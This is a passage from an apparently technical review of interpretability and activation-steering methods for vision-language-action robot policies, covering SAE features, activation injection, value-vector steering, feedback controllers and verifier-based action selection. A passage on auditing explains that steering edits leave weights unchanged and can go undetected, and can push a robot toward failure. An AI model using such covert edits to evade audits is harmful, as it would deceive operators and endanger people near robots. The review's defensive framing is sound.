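The classifier labelled 98.4% of the features in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 94.9% after fine-tuning on DROID, a more varied collection of robot recordings with 1,545 tasks. Averaged over four layers, the shares were 97.4% for LIBERO and 89.2% for DROID. For OpenVLA, the average was over 99%.

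These shares probably overstate how much the models memorise. Leaving aside the two smaller terms, a feature that switches on exactly once in every episode scores σ(−0.51), or 0.38, and counts as memorised despite being active in all of them. A feature for a rare object also scores low because the object appears in few episodes. One DROID feature, for example, is most active when the robot grips chess pieces in a particular office, but it also responds, more weakly, to chess boards elsewhere.

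Swann and colleagues recommend comparing the shares between models instead of taking them at face value, and they conclude that larger and more varied training data produces more general features. That is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for each dataset, so the LIBERO and DROID figures were measured differently. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures, plus three more and a newly trained classifier, to compare VLAs with policies that also represent an imagined future.

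Swann and colleagues then tested whether the general features influence the robot. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations of every token:

y′ = y + α · v

With the feature for the moment before a grasp, the robot moved to the object and hovered above it without picking it up. With the feature for carrying, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one run it pushed a basket out of the way. Both results match the names the researchers had given the features based on video, which makes those names much more credible. But they tried each feature on only three tasks, too few to estimate how reliably it works. Memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes apparently set off a remembered sequence.

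### Features tied to events

Matching features to video by hand is slow, and a feature can be active during a grasp without contributing to it. Jin and colleagues automated the search and then tested each candidate by switching it off:

1. They reduced the gripper's path to a few waypoints such that straight lines between them stayed close to the original path. Waypoints tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release.
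2. They grouped waypoints that recurred across rollouts of the same task into events, using the images, the robot's state and the progress of the task.
3. They ranked every feature by how clearly its activity spiked, rose or fell at those events.
4. They set the top features to zero one at a time, left the rest of the activations as they were, and ran the robot again.

In OpenVLA, removing one of the top five event features lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing one of the most active features lowered it to about 64%, and removing random features did not lower it. The timing of a feature's activity was evidently a better guide to its importance than the strength of that activity.

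The ranking was much less informative for π0.5. In its backbone, removing a single feature reduced success by at most three percentage points. In its action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature reduced success to nearly zero, whichever ranking the researchers used. The features also weren't specific to the events used to select them, since removing one reduced success on other tasks in the suite by about as much.

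Changing a feature's strength revealed more than removing it. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature in π0.5's expert by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 30 trials. A second feature added 7.2 centimetres in another task. But the first feature came from the random comparison sample, not from any ranking, so ranking features is not yet a dependable way to find one with a particular effect.

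The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real arm, which had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in the expert's last layer left the gripper further from the chips named in the instruction. They could disturb the arm's choice this way but not reliably control it.

### Accurate reconstructions that break the robot

An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still lose information needed to control the robot. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing OpenVLA's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. At layer 16 the reconstructions accounted for 99.9% of the variance, but the robot failed every time. OpenVLA chooses each motor value from 256 intervals, so a tiny error can make it pick the wrong one, which then affects the values that follow. When the robot failed, it typically stalled. OpenVLA output almost no movement, received the same image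 again, and the robot stayed where it was. π0.5, which generates continuous motion, kept a success rate above 95% in the same test.

However, continuous motion does not always protect a robot. Grant and colleagues compared SAEs that describe each token separately with SAEs that describe the average of all the tokens in an action chunk. The table gives success rates with the reconstruction in place, averaged over layers. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, GR00T N1.5 is NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, SmolVLA is a small model with 450 million weights, and X-VLA is designed to control different robot bodies.

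| Model | No SAE | Each token separately | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

The averaged SAE for π0.5 still explained more than 95% of the variance in what it reconstructed. But the average no longer distinguishes between approaching an object, grasping it and finishing the task, which the robot needs to do. Reconstruction error is a poor guide because it measures the size of what is missing, not how much the motion depends on it.

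Some of the damage comes from how the researchers returned the result to the network. In the table, they overwrote the original activations. When they instead added the SAE's change to the originals, success with averaged tokens rose from 0% to 73.3% in one test on OpenVLA-OFT. GR00T rose from 2.0% to 82.0% and X-VLA from 3.3% to 100%. The starting figures are far below those models' averages in the table, so the results seem to depend a lot on the layer or the set-up. Nobody has tried this for averaged tokens in π0.5, so its drop from 81% to 3% applies only to overwriting.

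Swann and colleagues write on their project page that the natural unit for robot data is the time step, which spans many tokens. Their steering avoids the problem because it adds a direction to the activations without changing anything else.

The effects of removing single features are also hard to interpret. When Grant and colleagues removed a feature associated with a concept such as "open" or "bowl", success did not change in 28% of combinations of concept and task for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They attribute this to redundancy, since several features can represent the same concept. But in most layers of π0.5's expert, 40% or more of the removals cut success by at least 50 percentage points. So a removal that has no effect doesn't prove that the concept is irrelevant, and a large drop in success shows that the robot needed the feature,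 but not what it needed it for.

### Activation injection

Injection avoids these problems because it needs no dictionary. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations H of a policy while it successfully carried out task A. They then gave it the scene and instruction of task B and overwrote its activations at chosen layers ℓ at every time step t:

H_t^(B,ℓ) ← H_t^(A,ℓ)

In an experiment on π0.5, the activations in the last two layers of the action expert were overwritten during a run in scene B with activations from a run in scene A. Suppose the task in scene A was "pick up the bowl". If the injected activations represent that goal, the robot should look for a bowl in scene B. If they represent a path, the gripper should go to where the bowl stood in scene A.

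The robot went to that place. In 1,968 episodes, π0.5 followed task A's motion 99.6% of the time and completed task B 2.6% of the time. Random activations of the same size disrupted the robot but pushed it towards task A's motion no more often than chance. Grant and colleagues call what they found a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a stored movement to fixed positions in the workspace.

The result was much weaker in some of the other models, and it depends on how one counts. At each step the researchers measured whether the robot's action a pointed more in the direction of A's action or of B's:

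Δ_t = cos(a_t, a_t^A) − cos(a_t, a_t^B)

They treated steps where Δ_t was between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties and left them out. The table shows how often the robot followed A without and with the ties.

| Model | Ties excluded | Ties included | Basis of the figure with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | Actions |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | Actions |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | Actions |
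| X-VLA | – | 52.8% | Gripper velocity |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | Gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | Whole episodes |

For X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, so the 99.8% figure covers only the other 40%. GR00T's figure falls from 57.0% to 6.7% mainly because the measure changes from the commanded action to the gripper's movement. Even π0.5 looks less uniform when the comparison uses the shape of the whole path. By that measure, 87.0% of 338 sampled episodes were closer to A than to B, and on LIBERO-Long 45.8% of 24 episodes were.

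SmolVLA's rate is low partly because of the method. The rate combines 78.6% for injection into the expert with 25.6% for injection into the backbone, whereas the rate for π0.5 comes from the expert alone. The intervention was also milder in SmolVLA, because the researchers could replace only one component of each layer's output and the rest of B's activations passed through. The sixth policy, ACT, has no language input, and the injection had no effect on it.

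### How much of the result is built in

Layer 17 is the last layer of π0.5's expert. After the researchers overwrite its output, the network has almost no computation left that the objects in scene B could influence. When Grant and colleagues also reused A's starting noise, the robot's action was identical to the recorded one. The injection then amounts to playing back A's motor commands, so a rate close to 100% is much less surprising than it first appears.

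Weaker injections are more informative. When the researchers blended A's and B's activations equally, 34 of 35 episodes still followed A. At a quarter of full strength, only 4 did, and success on B's task fell from 34 of 35 episodes to 19.

They repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a version of π0.5 that they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected activations from stacking blocks, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials, and the failures began with a missed grasp of the toy. The arm never performed the uninstructed task without injection, and did so once in 48 trials when they injected random activations.

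Next they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, either on nothing or on another block. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. But without injection, when the instruction named the recorded task, the arm reached the object in its new place.

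The 50 trials therefore show that the injected activations contain a path to particular coordinates, which the network had computed from pictures of the old layout. The trials don't show that π0.5 ignores an object's position when it computes activations from current pictures. The runs without injection suggest that it takes the position into account, at least on this arm.

### Failures when objects move

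Grant and colleagues offer these motor programs as the explanation for a well-known weakness. In LIBERO-Plus (2025), a tougher version of the LIBERO benchmark, Fei and colleagues found that the success of current VLAs falls sharply under small changes. On LIBERO-PRO, a similar benchmark, moving objects reduced success to 0% for OpenVLA and π0, and from 92–98% to 8–38% for π0.5.

The best support for the explanation comes from rollouts without injection. In one LIBERO-Long task, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive series but succeeded on 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed on all 25 of those layouts, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23, so the task was feasible. Changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up. Both findings fit a robot that has learned a few paths and picks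 one based on the general look of the scene.

Huang and colleagues instead attribute similar failures on real robots to fine-tuning, which they say degrades the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes still decode the relevant information with over 99% accuracy, so the fault must lie later, in the part that generates actions. However, that figure is for identifying the type of instruction, which is weak evidence that the network has located a moved object. A probe for the object's position would be a better test. If its output followed the object to its new place while the gripper went to the old one, that would suggest the image processing was not at fault.

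It is also uncertain whether the coordinates are absolute. The robot might aim at positions relative to the table or to other objects, which would often give the same results in these experiments. Grant and colleagues note that shifting the entire scene would distinguish the two possibilities, but they have not tried it.

### What happens to the instruction

The same probes show that the instruction reaches the late layers of every model with language input. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it still completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. The network encodes the change in wording, but its behaviour doesn't reflect it.

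This is consistent with π0.5 using language, because "Don't pick up the bowl" still names the right object and action, and demonstrations of a robot obeying a "don't" are presumably rare. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success dropped from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone does not identify the task. It dropped from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals more about the task. Models also differ widely. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.0% of the time on LIBERO-Object, while SmolVLA never succeeded.

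Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked more closely at which words matter. They used π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of NVIDIA's model, on 10,000 recorded time steps from LIBERO-Long. They altered each instruction in one of five ways: a synonym, a more general word, a reversed direction such as "left" for "right", an object that was not in the scene, or no text at all. Then they restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured the effect:

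effect(ℓ) = M(original activations restored at layer ℓ) − M(altered instruction)

M is the error between the predicted motion and the human demonstration. A large change in M means the layer carries information from the instruction that influences the motion.

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to missing text, but surprisingly little when the text named an object that wasn't there. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for one that was present. The models seem to choose the object largely from the images, which agrees with the finding that changing an object's name did not redirect π0.5's gripper.

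Wulff and Cangelosi did not run a robot, and M always compares the motion with the original demonstration. If the instruction were changed to "right" and the model correctly went right, that would therefore count as an error. The experiment can show that a word influences the motion, but not that the model understands the word.

Their study also found that a popular shortcut can fail. Measuring the exact effects of restoring activations takes a separate run for every layer and position, so researchers often estimate them from a gradient. The estimates matched the exact results closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and the estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign. An auditor would have to check the shortcut on each new model before relying on it.

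In GR00T, reversed directions greatly affected the motion but barely changed the overall pattern of activations. A monitor that checked only for large changes in activations would miss them.

### Complete accounts and narrower questions

Language models are easier to study than VLAs, partly because their text output helps researchers name features and experiments don't require a robot to finish a task. Even so, they have been hard to explain completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the cause of a particular unwanted action. Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons for the change, including that newer models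 do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

A full account of a VLA is therefore unlikely soon, especially as most of the features found so far have no reliable name, but investigating a single accident requires much less. For the cup that fell short of the shelf, an investigator could reproduce the failure in a simulator, find a nearly identical run that succeeded, and use the same starting noise in both. The investigator could then copy activations from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, and only for the image squares that show the shelf. If that moved the release point onto the shelf, the fault would probably lie in how the network represented the shelf. Copying the whole last layer would correct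 the motion whatever the cause, so it would not help locate the fault.

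## Steering by editing activations

Copying activations from one run into another can reproduce only what the robot has already done. Activation steering gives more freedom. It edits a policy's activations while the robot works, for instance to make the arm move more slowly or lift objects higher, without retraining the network. If an edit labelled "slow" slows the robot down, that is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers have found the network's own concept of slowness.

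### Value vectors

Häon and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind for VLAs. It works on the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which processes one token at a time after attention has mixed them. The output of this part is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x) · w₁ + f₂(x) · w₂ + … + f_m(x) · w_m

Here x is the token's activations on entering the feed-forward part. Each w is a value vector, a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. Each f(x) is a single activation, which the network computes afresh and which sets how much of that value vector goes into the output. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors. The method has three steps:

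1. Translate each value vector into words, by multiplying it by the matrix that the model uses at its last layer to score the vocabulary. One vector in π0, for example, promotes "tough", "strength" and "strong".
2. Group the vectors that promote related words, such as "slow" or "up", by hand or with a clustering algorithm.
3. While the robot runs, set the activations of that group S to a constant α:

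f̃ᵢ(x) = α if i is in S, and fᵢ(x) otherwise

If a "slow" vector would normally have an activation of 2 and α is 10, the output shifts by 8 times that vector. The shift then passes through the remaining layers and may change the motion.

The first step, interpreting value vectors by their top tokens, might not work in a model that outputs motor values. To check, the researchers took ten random value vectors from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was trained from. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. About as many vectors were interpretable in π0 as in PaliGemma, so robot training had preserved most of the vocabulary.

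The words seem to be a better guide to what the vectors do in later layers. Activating "up" vectors from the second half of OpenVLA displaced the gripper about twelve times as far, on average, as activating those from the first half.

### Fast, slow, high and low

The main simulated test used OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, with groups of 10 or 20 vectors and values of α from 2 to 20. The arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups, and up to 148.54% further in some configurations. We can't tell from this comparison whether the "fast" groups sped the arm up or the "slow" groups slowed it down. Distance is also a crude measure, because an arm that goes off course travels further.

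The test on a real arm, a UR5, had better controls. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, on deliberately varied demonstrations. In one task, people carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level. In the other, they moved a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then set six value vectors to 10 and compared the results against no intervention, six random vectors, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction.

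The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements. Random vectors made little difference, and changing the instruction had less effect than steering. But the "high" and "fast" vectors produced movements much like those with no intervention. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movement as high and fast, but this is untested.

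In the speed test, the software computed the next action for each version of the policy, but the robot executed only the unsteered action. The result therefore shows that "slow" vectors shrink the predicted movements along the unsteered path, but not that a robot steered this way would finish its task.

### Feedback while the robot moves

Keeping the steering strength α constant can make the robot fail its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a fine-tuned OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites. The model succeeded 71.37% of the time without steering, but as little as 1.8% of the time with strong constant steering. In one example, steering the robot upwards made it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to put a mug in.

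They replaced the constant with feedback. At each step their software measures the error e, which is the gap between the desired and the actual height, and computes

α_t = K_P · e_t + K_I · (sum of all errors so far) + K_D · (e_t − e_{t−1})

This is a standard formula from classical robotics, and it kept success close to the unsteered rate. A controller trained by reinforcement learning reached 73.88% success when steering height and 76.12% when steering speed. However, its reward included task success, so it learned to help with the task as well as to steer. It also adds a second learned component to audit.

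Babu and colleagues also object to treating "speed" as something a value vector represents. Their policy receives only the current observation, so it cannot compute how fast the arm has been moving. It can still output a longer or shorter next movement, so a "fast" vector may promote large movements without the network having any measure of speed.

### The smallest sufficient correction

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from measurements of the robot's behaviour instead of words. They train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to estimate a quantity such as how high the robot will lift an object. Its input is the average of all the tokens' activations at one layer. If the estimate ŷ is already in the desired range, the software does nothing. If it is below the minimum, the software adds to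 every token

u = (y_min − ŷ) · p / ‖p‖²

where p holds the probe's constants, one for each activation. Suppose there are two activations, p is (3, 4), the estimate is 10 centimetres and the minimum is 20. Then u is 10 · (3, 4) / 25, or (1.2, 1.6). This raises the estimate by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10 centimetres, and no smaller change would be enough. The whole procedure adds about 1% to the computing time.

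They tested it on π0.5, running 100 rollouts of the simulated wine bottle task and 50 of each task on a real arm. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the robot made the preferred choice.

| Preferred choice | No steering | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
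| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Value vectors helped in three tasks but made performance much worse with the wine bottle. The observer did better in all four. Its two perfect scores are impressive, but they don't rule out occasional errors, since a robot that picked the wrong object 6% of the time would still complete 50 rollouts without an error about one time in twenty.

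The method guarantees only that the observer's estimate falls in the range, so the arm may not do what the estimate predicts. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety. For simple height limits, directly limiting the commanded motion is easier and worked well in their tests. Observers are more useful for choices that motor limits cannot express, such as where to hold a mug.

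### Directions from contrasting examples

Another way to find a direction is to compare activations from two kinds of situation. Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, did this with an SAE that others had trained on the text model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The VLA they studied, Magma, uses that model as its language component, so they inserted the SAE at the matching layer, the 25th. They collected pairs of similar scenes, one where the gripper should open and one where it should close, and averaged the differences in SAE features between them. They then added a multiple of the result while the robot ran.

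In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, the edit made the gripper open more often. Feature 4909 was among the most important features, so a dictionary learned from text can contain a feature that affects a robot's gripper. But strengthening that feature also activated many others. The experiment covered one task and one behaviour, and Khan and colleagues give no success rate, so the extra opening may not have helped the robot complete the task.

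Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, compare successful rollouts with failed ones. They expected the difference to involve several directions, so they construct a filter for a whole subspace. For each direction in the action expert's activations, a first filter keeps the share

s / (s + c)

where s is how much successful runs vary along that direction and c is a constant. A second filter does the same for failed runs. The software combines them into a filter C, which keeps directions that are prominent in successes and not in failures, and applies it partially:

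h′ = ((1 − β) · I + β · C) · h

where h is the original activations, I leaves them unchanged and β sets the strength. Take c = 1 and β = 0.5, and a direction with a variance of 9 in successful runs. If its variance in failed runs is also 9, the filter reduces the activation to 55% of its value. If it is only 0.25, 87% remains.

The filter, fitted on 15 rollouts per task, raised π0.5's average success rate on LIBERO-Long from 43% to 80%. Adding a single direction raised it by 4 percentage points and steering with an SAE by 17, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same rollouts lowered it by 3. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens that vary from run to run, the filter raised the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 from 59% to 75%.

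The LIBERO result is less dramatic than it looks because Miao and colleagues used a version of π0.5 from early in fine-tuning that still failed often. They chose it because the fully trained model rarely fails there. The RoboCasa models, GR00T and Diffusion Policy, were fully trained and gained less, at 12 to 16 points for the filters that used both successes and failures. *RoboIRS* (2026) likewise derives a steering vector from successful and failed rollouts, aiming to help policies in unfamiliar conditions.

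### Training only selected attention heads

Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, call their method Robotic Steering, but it changes the model's weights rather than editing its activations while the robot runs. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with different weights. The backbone of π0 has 18 layers with 8 heads each.

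The researchers rank the heads using 20 demonstrations of a task. For each moment in a demonstration, they find the moments in other demonstrations when a head's activations were most similar, average the movements people made at those moments, and compare that average with the actual movement. A head ranks highly if similar activations occur with similar movements. The researchers then train the 20 highest-ranked heads and their associated feed-forward weights.

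On five tasks with a real arm, π0 averaged 69.5% success with the method and 53.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. π0.5 averaged 68.5% with the method and 61.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, although it got slightly worse at pressing a button. The method trained 96% fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning.

This is good evidence for a more efficient way to train, but the ranking does not identify the heads that cause the robot's behaviour. In one comparison, Mitra and colleagues chose heads by a more direct test of causal importance, picking those whose disruption did the most damage. Training those heads gave 15% success on placing a marker in a mug, compared with 80% for the heads chosen by similarity. Training the chosen heads without the feed-forward weights gave 10% success.

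### What a successful edit proves

If editing activations along a direction changes the robot's behaviour, and a random edit of the same size does not, then that direction influences behaviour, which a probe cannot establish. Swann and colleagues' edits provide the same kind of evidence. They left the robot hovering above an object without grasping it.

A group's label can make its vectors seem more uniform than they are. Of the six vectors in Häon and colleagues' "slow" group for the UR5, three mainly promoted "safe" and related words, because the researchers had searched for both terms. Two of the six "low" vectors also promoted "high". The researchers also warn that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". The two would look alike in a measurement of speed, but a person waiting for the robot to bring a cup would notice the difference.

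In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in DualVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings. They strengthened value vectors for "forward" and suppressed those for "turn". Left turns fell by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%, although suppressing a clean concept of turning should have reduced both. The test covered only five episodes, so the imbalance could be partly due to chance.

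In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA-OFT in a scene with a white mug and a yellow-and-white one, using an activation direction for approaching the yellow-and-white mug. After 2.4 seconds the gripper was 24.1 centimetres from that mug, compared with 26.9 without steering, but it was still heading for the white mug. The label "approach the yellow-and-white mug" therefore describes the direction's effect on that distance, but not the robot's goal.

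Jeong and colleagues also show why a direction that predicts a quantity well may work badly for controlling it. Steering along an ordinary probe's direction for gripper height moved the gripper 4.2 millimetres the wrong way. When they accounted for how the last part of the network turns activations into motion, the same amount of steering raised the gripper by 9.8 millimetres.

The same doubt applies to the observers used for the banana and the glass bowl. The researchers fitted them to rollouts in which the robot had picked one object or the other. The banana observer could have learned to distinguish safe from unsafe, a banana from a fork, or yellow from grey, and any of these distinctions would have scored 100%. Replacing the fork with a yellow plastic spoon would help show which one it learned.

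Fine-tuning can make a correct label wrong, because changing the weights can alter a value vector or the way later layers respond to it. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of value vectors can shift between models and tasks, and write that they do not fully understand how fine-tuning affects steering. Encouragingly, DualVLN had kept the word-related vectors of the model it came from, and strengthening "left" while suppressing "right" still increased left turns by 7.8%. But a developer would have to repeat the tests after every update.

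Steering can also correct an error without showing what caused it. Suppose a robot drops a cup four centimetres short of a shelf, and an engineer finds an edit that moves the release point four centimetres forward. The cup now lands on the shelf whether the original error came from glare, the wording of the command or a habit of the people who gave the demonstrations.

Makowski and colleagues used steering to make the navigation model AwareVLN write out its reasoning after it had got lost or stuck in a loop. Success in more than 40 real-world trials rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. But they steered only after a failure and did not compare this with letting the robot try again without steering, so some of the recoveries may have come from the extra attempt rather than the reasoning.

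### Adjustment and audit

An engineer who wants a robot to carry cups lower can test an edit by measuring the height of the cups. The edit succeeds if it lowers them and the robot still finishes its work, even if the activations are mislabeled and nobody knows why the edit works. An auditor who asks why the robot carried a cup too high last Tuesday needs to know what happened in that run, and setting a group of activations to 10 creates a situation that may never have occurred in it.

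A better test would start from the recorded run. If the "up" vectors were unusually active, the auditor could restore the same images and starting noise, return those activations to their normal level and see whether the cup stays low. If it does, the auditor would have found one cause but would still need to find out what made the vectors so active.

All these methods require access to the network's internals. Finding value vectors requires the weights, and the other edits require software that can read and change activations during a run. Mitra and colleagues list the need for open weights as a limitation of their method. A customer who uses a policy through a cloud service can't use any of them. The provider could offer a "slower" setting, but the customer could only test its effects.

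Auditors also have to check whether a policy has been steered. Miao and colleagues warn that a steered policy is hard to distinguish from an unsteered one by its actions alone, and that the same technique could push a robot towards failure. Most of these edits leave the weights untouched, so comparing a robot's weight file with the approved version would not reveal them. The researchers recommend that operators log every filter they apply and monitor the robot's output separately. Without such a log, an investigator could replay an accident with the right weights, images and starting noise and still not be running the same controller.

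## Steering by choosing among proposed actions

A customer who uses a policy through a cloud service can't edit its activations, but may be able to choose among its outputs. Selection steering leaves the policy unchanged. It samples several candidate motions and executes the one that a second model, the verifier model, ranks highest. In many policies, the candidates differ because they start from different random noise.

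The full loop has four steps:

1. The policy proposes N action sequences for the current observation.
2. A predictor estimates the outcome of each one.
3. The verifier model scores the outcomes against the instruction.
4. The robot executes the sequence with the best score, takes new pictures and starts again.

In symbols, the robot executes

a* = the aⁱ among a¹, …, aᴺ with the highest E[ R(o; ℓ) ]

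where o is what the cameras would record if the robot executed aⁱ, ℓ is the instruction, R is the verifier's score and E averages over the possible outcomes. The word "verifier" promises too much, since R is itself a learned estimate and proves nothing.

### Scoring the action directly

The simplest versions skip the prediction step. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) introduced V-GPS, whose verifier is a value function like the one in SayCan, but it scores individual movements instead of whole skills. The researchers trained it on about 175,000 recorded episodes, marking the last three steps of each as success. On a real arm, V-GPS raised the average success rate of a small policy called Octo from 24% to 44% over six tasks. Octo tended to drop a mushroom before reaching the target cloth, and V-GPS favoured candidates that kept the gripper closed for longer.

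*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, built for OpenVLA, that samples a few actions, fits a bell curve to them and draws more candidates from the curve. Its verifier has seven billion weights, as many as OpenVLA. The researchers trained it on 20 million pairs of actions, labelling as better whichever action was closer to the one a human demonstrator had taken. In real-world tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded 60% of the time, OpenVLA alone 35% and OpenVLA with V-GPS 30%. The last two figures differ by only two attempts out of 40, which is too few to show that V-GPS did any harm. The low score is consistent, though, with Nakamoto and colleagues' acknowledgement that V-GPS's value function works poorly with unseen objects and wording.

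A side experiment by Kwok and colleagues shows that a good enough verifier can largely make up for a poor policy, given enough candidate actions. They simulated a perfect verifier that always picked the candidate closest to the human's action. Choosing among more than 100 random actions this way gave a smaller error than using the single action OpenVLA proposed.

Some developers now focus on improving the verifier. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate candidate actions from several rewordings of the instruction as well as from random noise, because VLAs often react to wording that shouldn't matter. They report that training a verifier on a given dataset improved results more than training the policy further on the same data, by 22% on familiar simulated tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones.

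None of these verifiers outputs a reason for its score. An auditor reading the log would see that one candidate scored 0.8 and another 0.6, but would have to investigate the verifier to find out why.

### FOREWARN: describing each outcome in words

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, a system that provides a description with its choices. Its policy is a diffusion model trained on 100 demonstrations per task. At each decision, the system samples 100 action plans and reduces them to six candidates by grouping similar ones.

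A separate network, the world model, then predicts how the scene would change under each candidate. The researchers trained it on the demonstrations and on 250 of the policy's own attempts, including failures, so that it could also predict bad outcomes. For each of the next 64 time steps, it outputs a latent state (a list of numbers, like the activations inside a policy).

A language model can't read these numbers without further training. FOREWARN passes every fourth state through a single linear layer, which converts it into a token for Llama-3.2-11B, an open vision-language model. The researchers wrote descriptions of what the robot actually did in the recorded attempts, such as grasping the cup by its handle, and fine-tuned Llama to produce them from the predicted states. "Alignment" in the paper refers to this matching of two representations, not to human values. Llama then receives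 the instruction with all six descriptions and picks one.

The researchers tested FOREWARN on a real arm with three tasks: serving a cup of water without touching the inside, lifting a bag of crisps without crushing them, and moving a fork into a bowl hygienically. They then changed the instructions so that a different motion was correct. In the new cup task, for example, the handle was covered in oil. They compared FOREWARN with the policy alone and with three partial versions of the system. Each figure in the table is based on 20 attempts.

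| Method | Cup / bag / fork | Same tasks, changed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% / 20% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% / 70% / 70% | 80% / 70% / 60% |
| Classifier that labels predicted states as success or failure | 80% / 70% / 70% | 0% / 10% / 20% |
| Llama choosing from predicted states, no descriptions | 80% / 40% / 50% | 30% / 40% / 30% |
| Llama describing actions, no world model | 40% / 20% / 20% | 30% / 50% / 20% |

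The classifier matched FOREWARN until the instructions changed. It had learned which outcomes counted as success under the old instructions and kept choosing them, so with an oily handle it did much worse than no steering. FOREWARN put the outcome into words, which let Llama use prior knowledge about oil.

The descriptions were right 82% of the time, averaged over the cup and bag tasks. GPT-4o, a much more capable general model at the time, reached only 52% when given images of the actual outcomes. This complicates a common argument in this literature, that checking a plan is easier than producing one. Checking may be easier when the question is which bin a cup ended up in, but seeing exactly where a gripper touched a bag was evidently hard.

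A correct prediction can also rest on a wrong description. In a separate test, FOREWARN predicted whether individual plans for the bag would succeed. It predicted the outcome correctly for 15 of 20 plans but described only 14 correctly, so at least one correct prediction rested on a wrong description.

### Checking against a written plan or a drawn path

*Do What You Say* compares outcomes with the robot's own plan, whereas *From Foresight to Forethought* compares them with the user's instruction. The policy in *Do What You Say*, a version of π0, writes down the whole plan, the steps it has completed and the step it will do next. The software samples ten action sequences for that step, runs each in its own copy of the simulator, and gives GPT-4o the plan with images of the start and the predicted end. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

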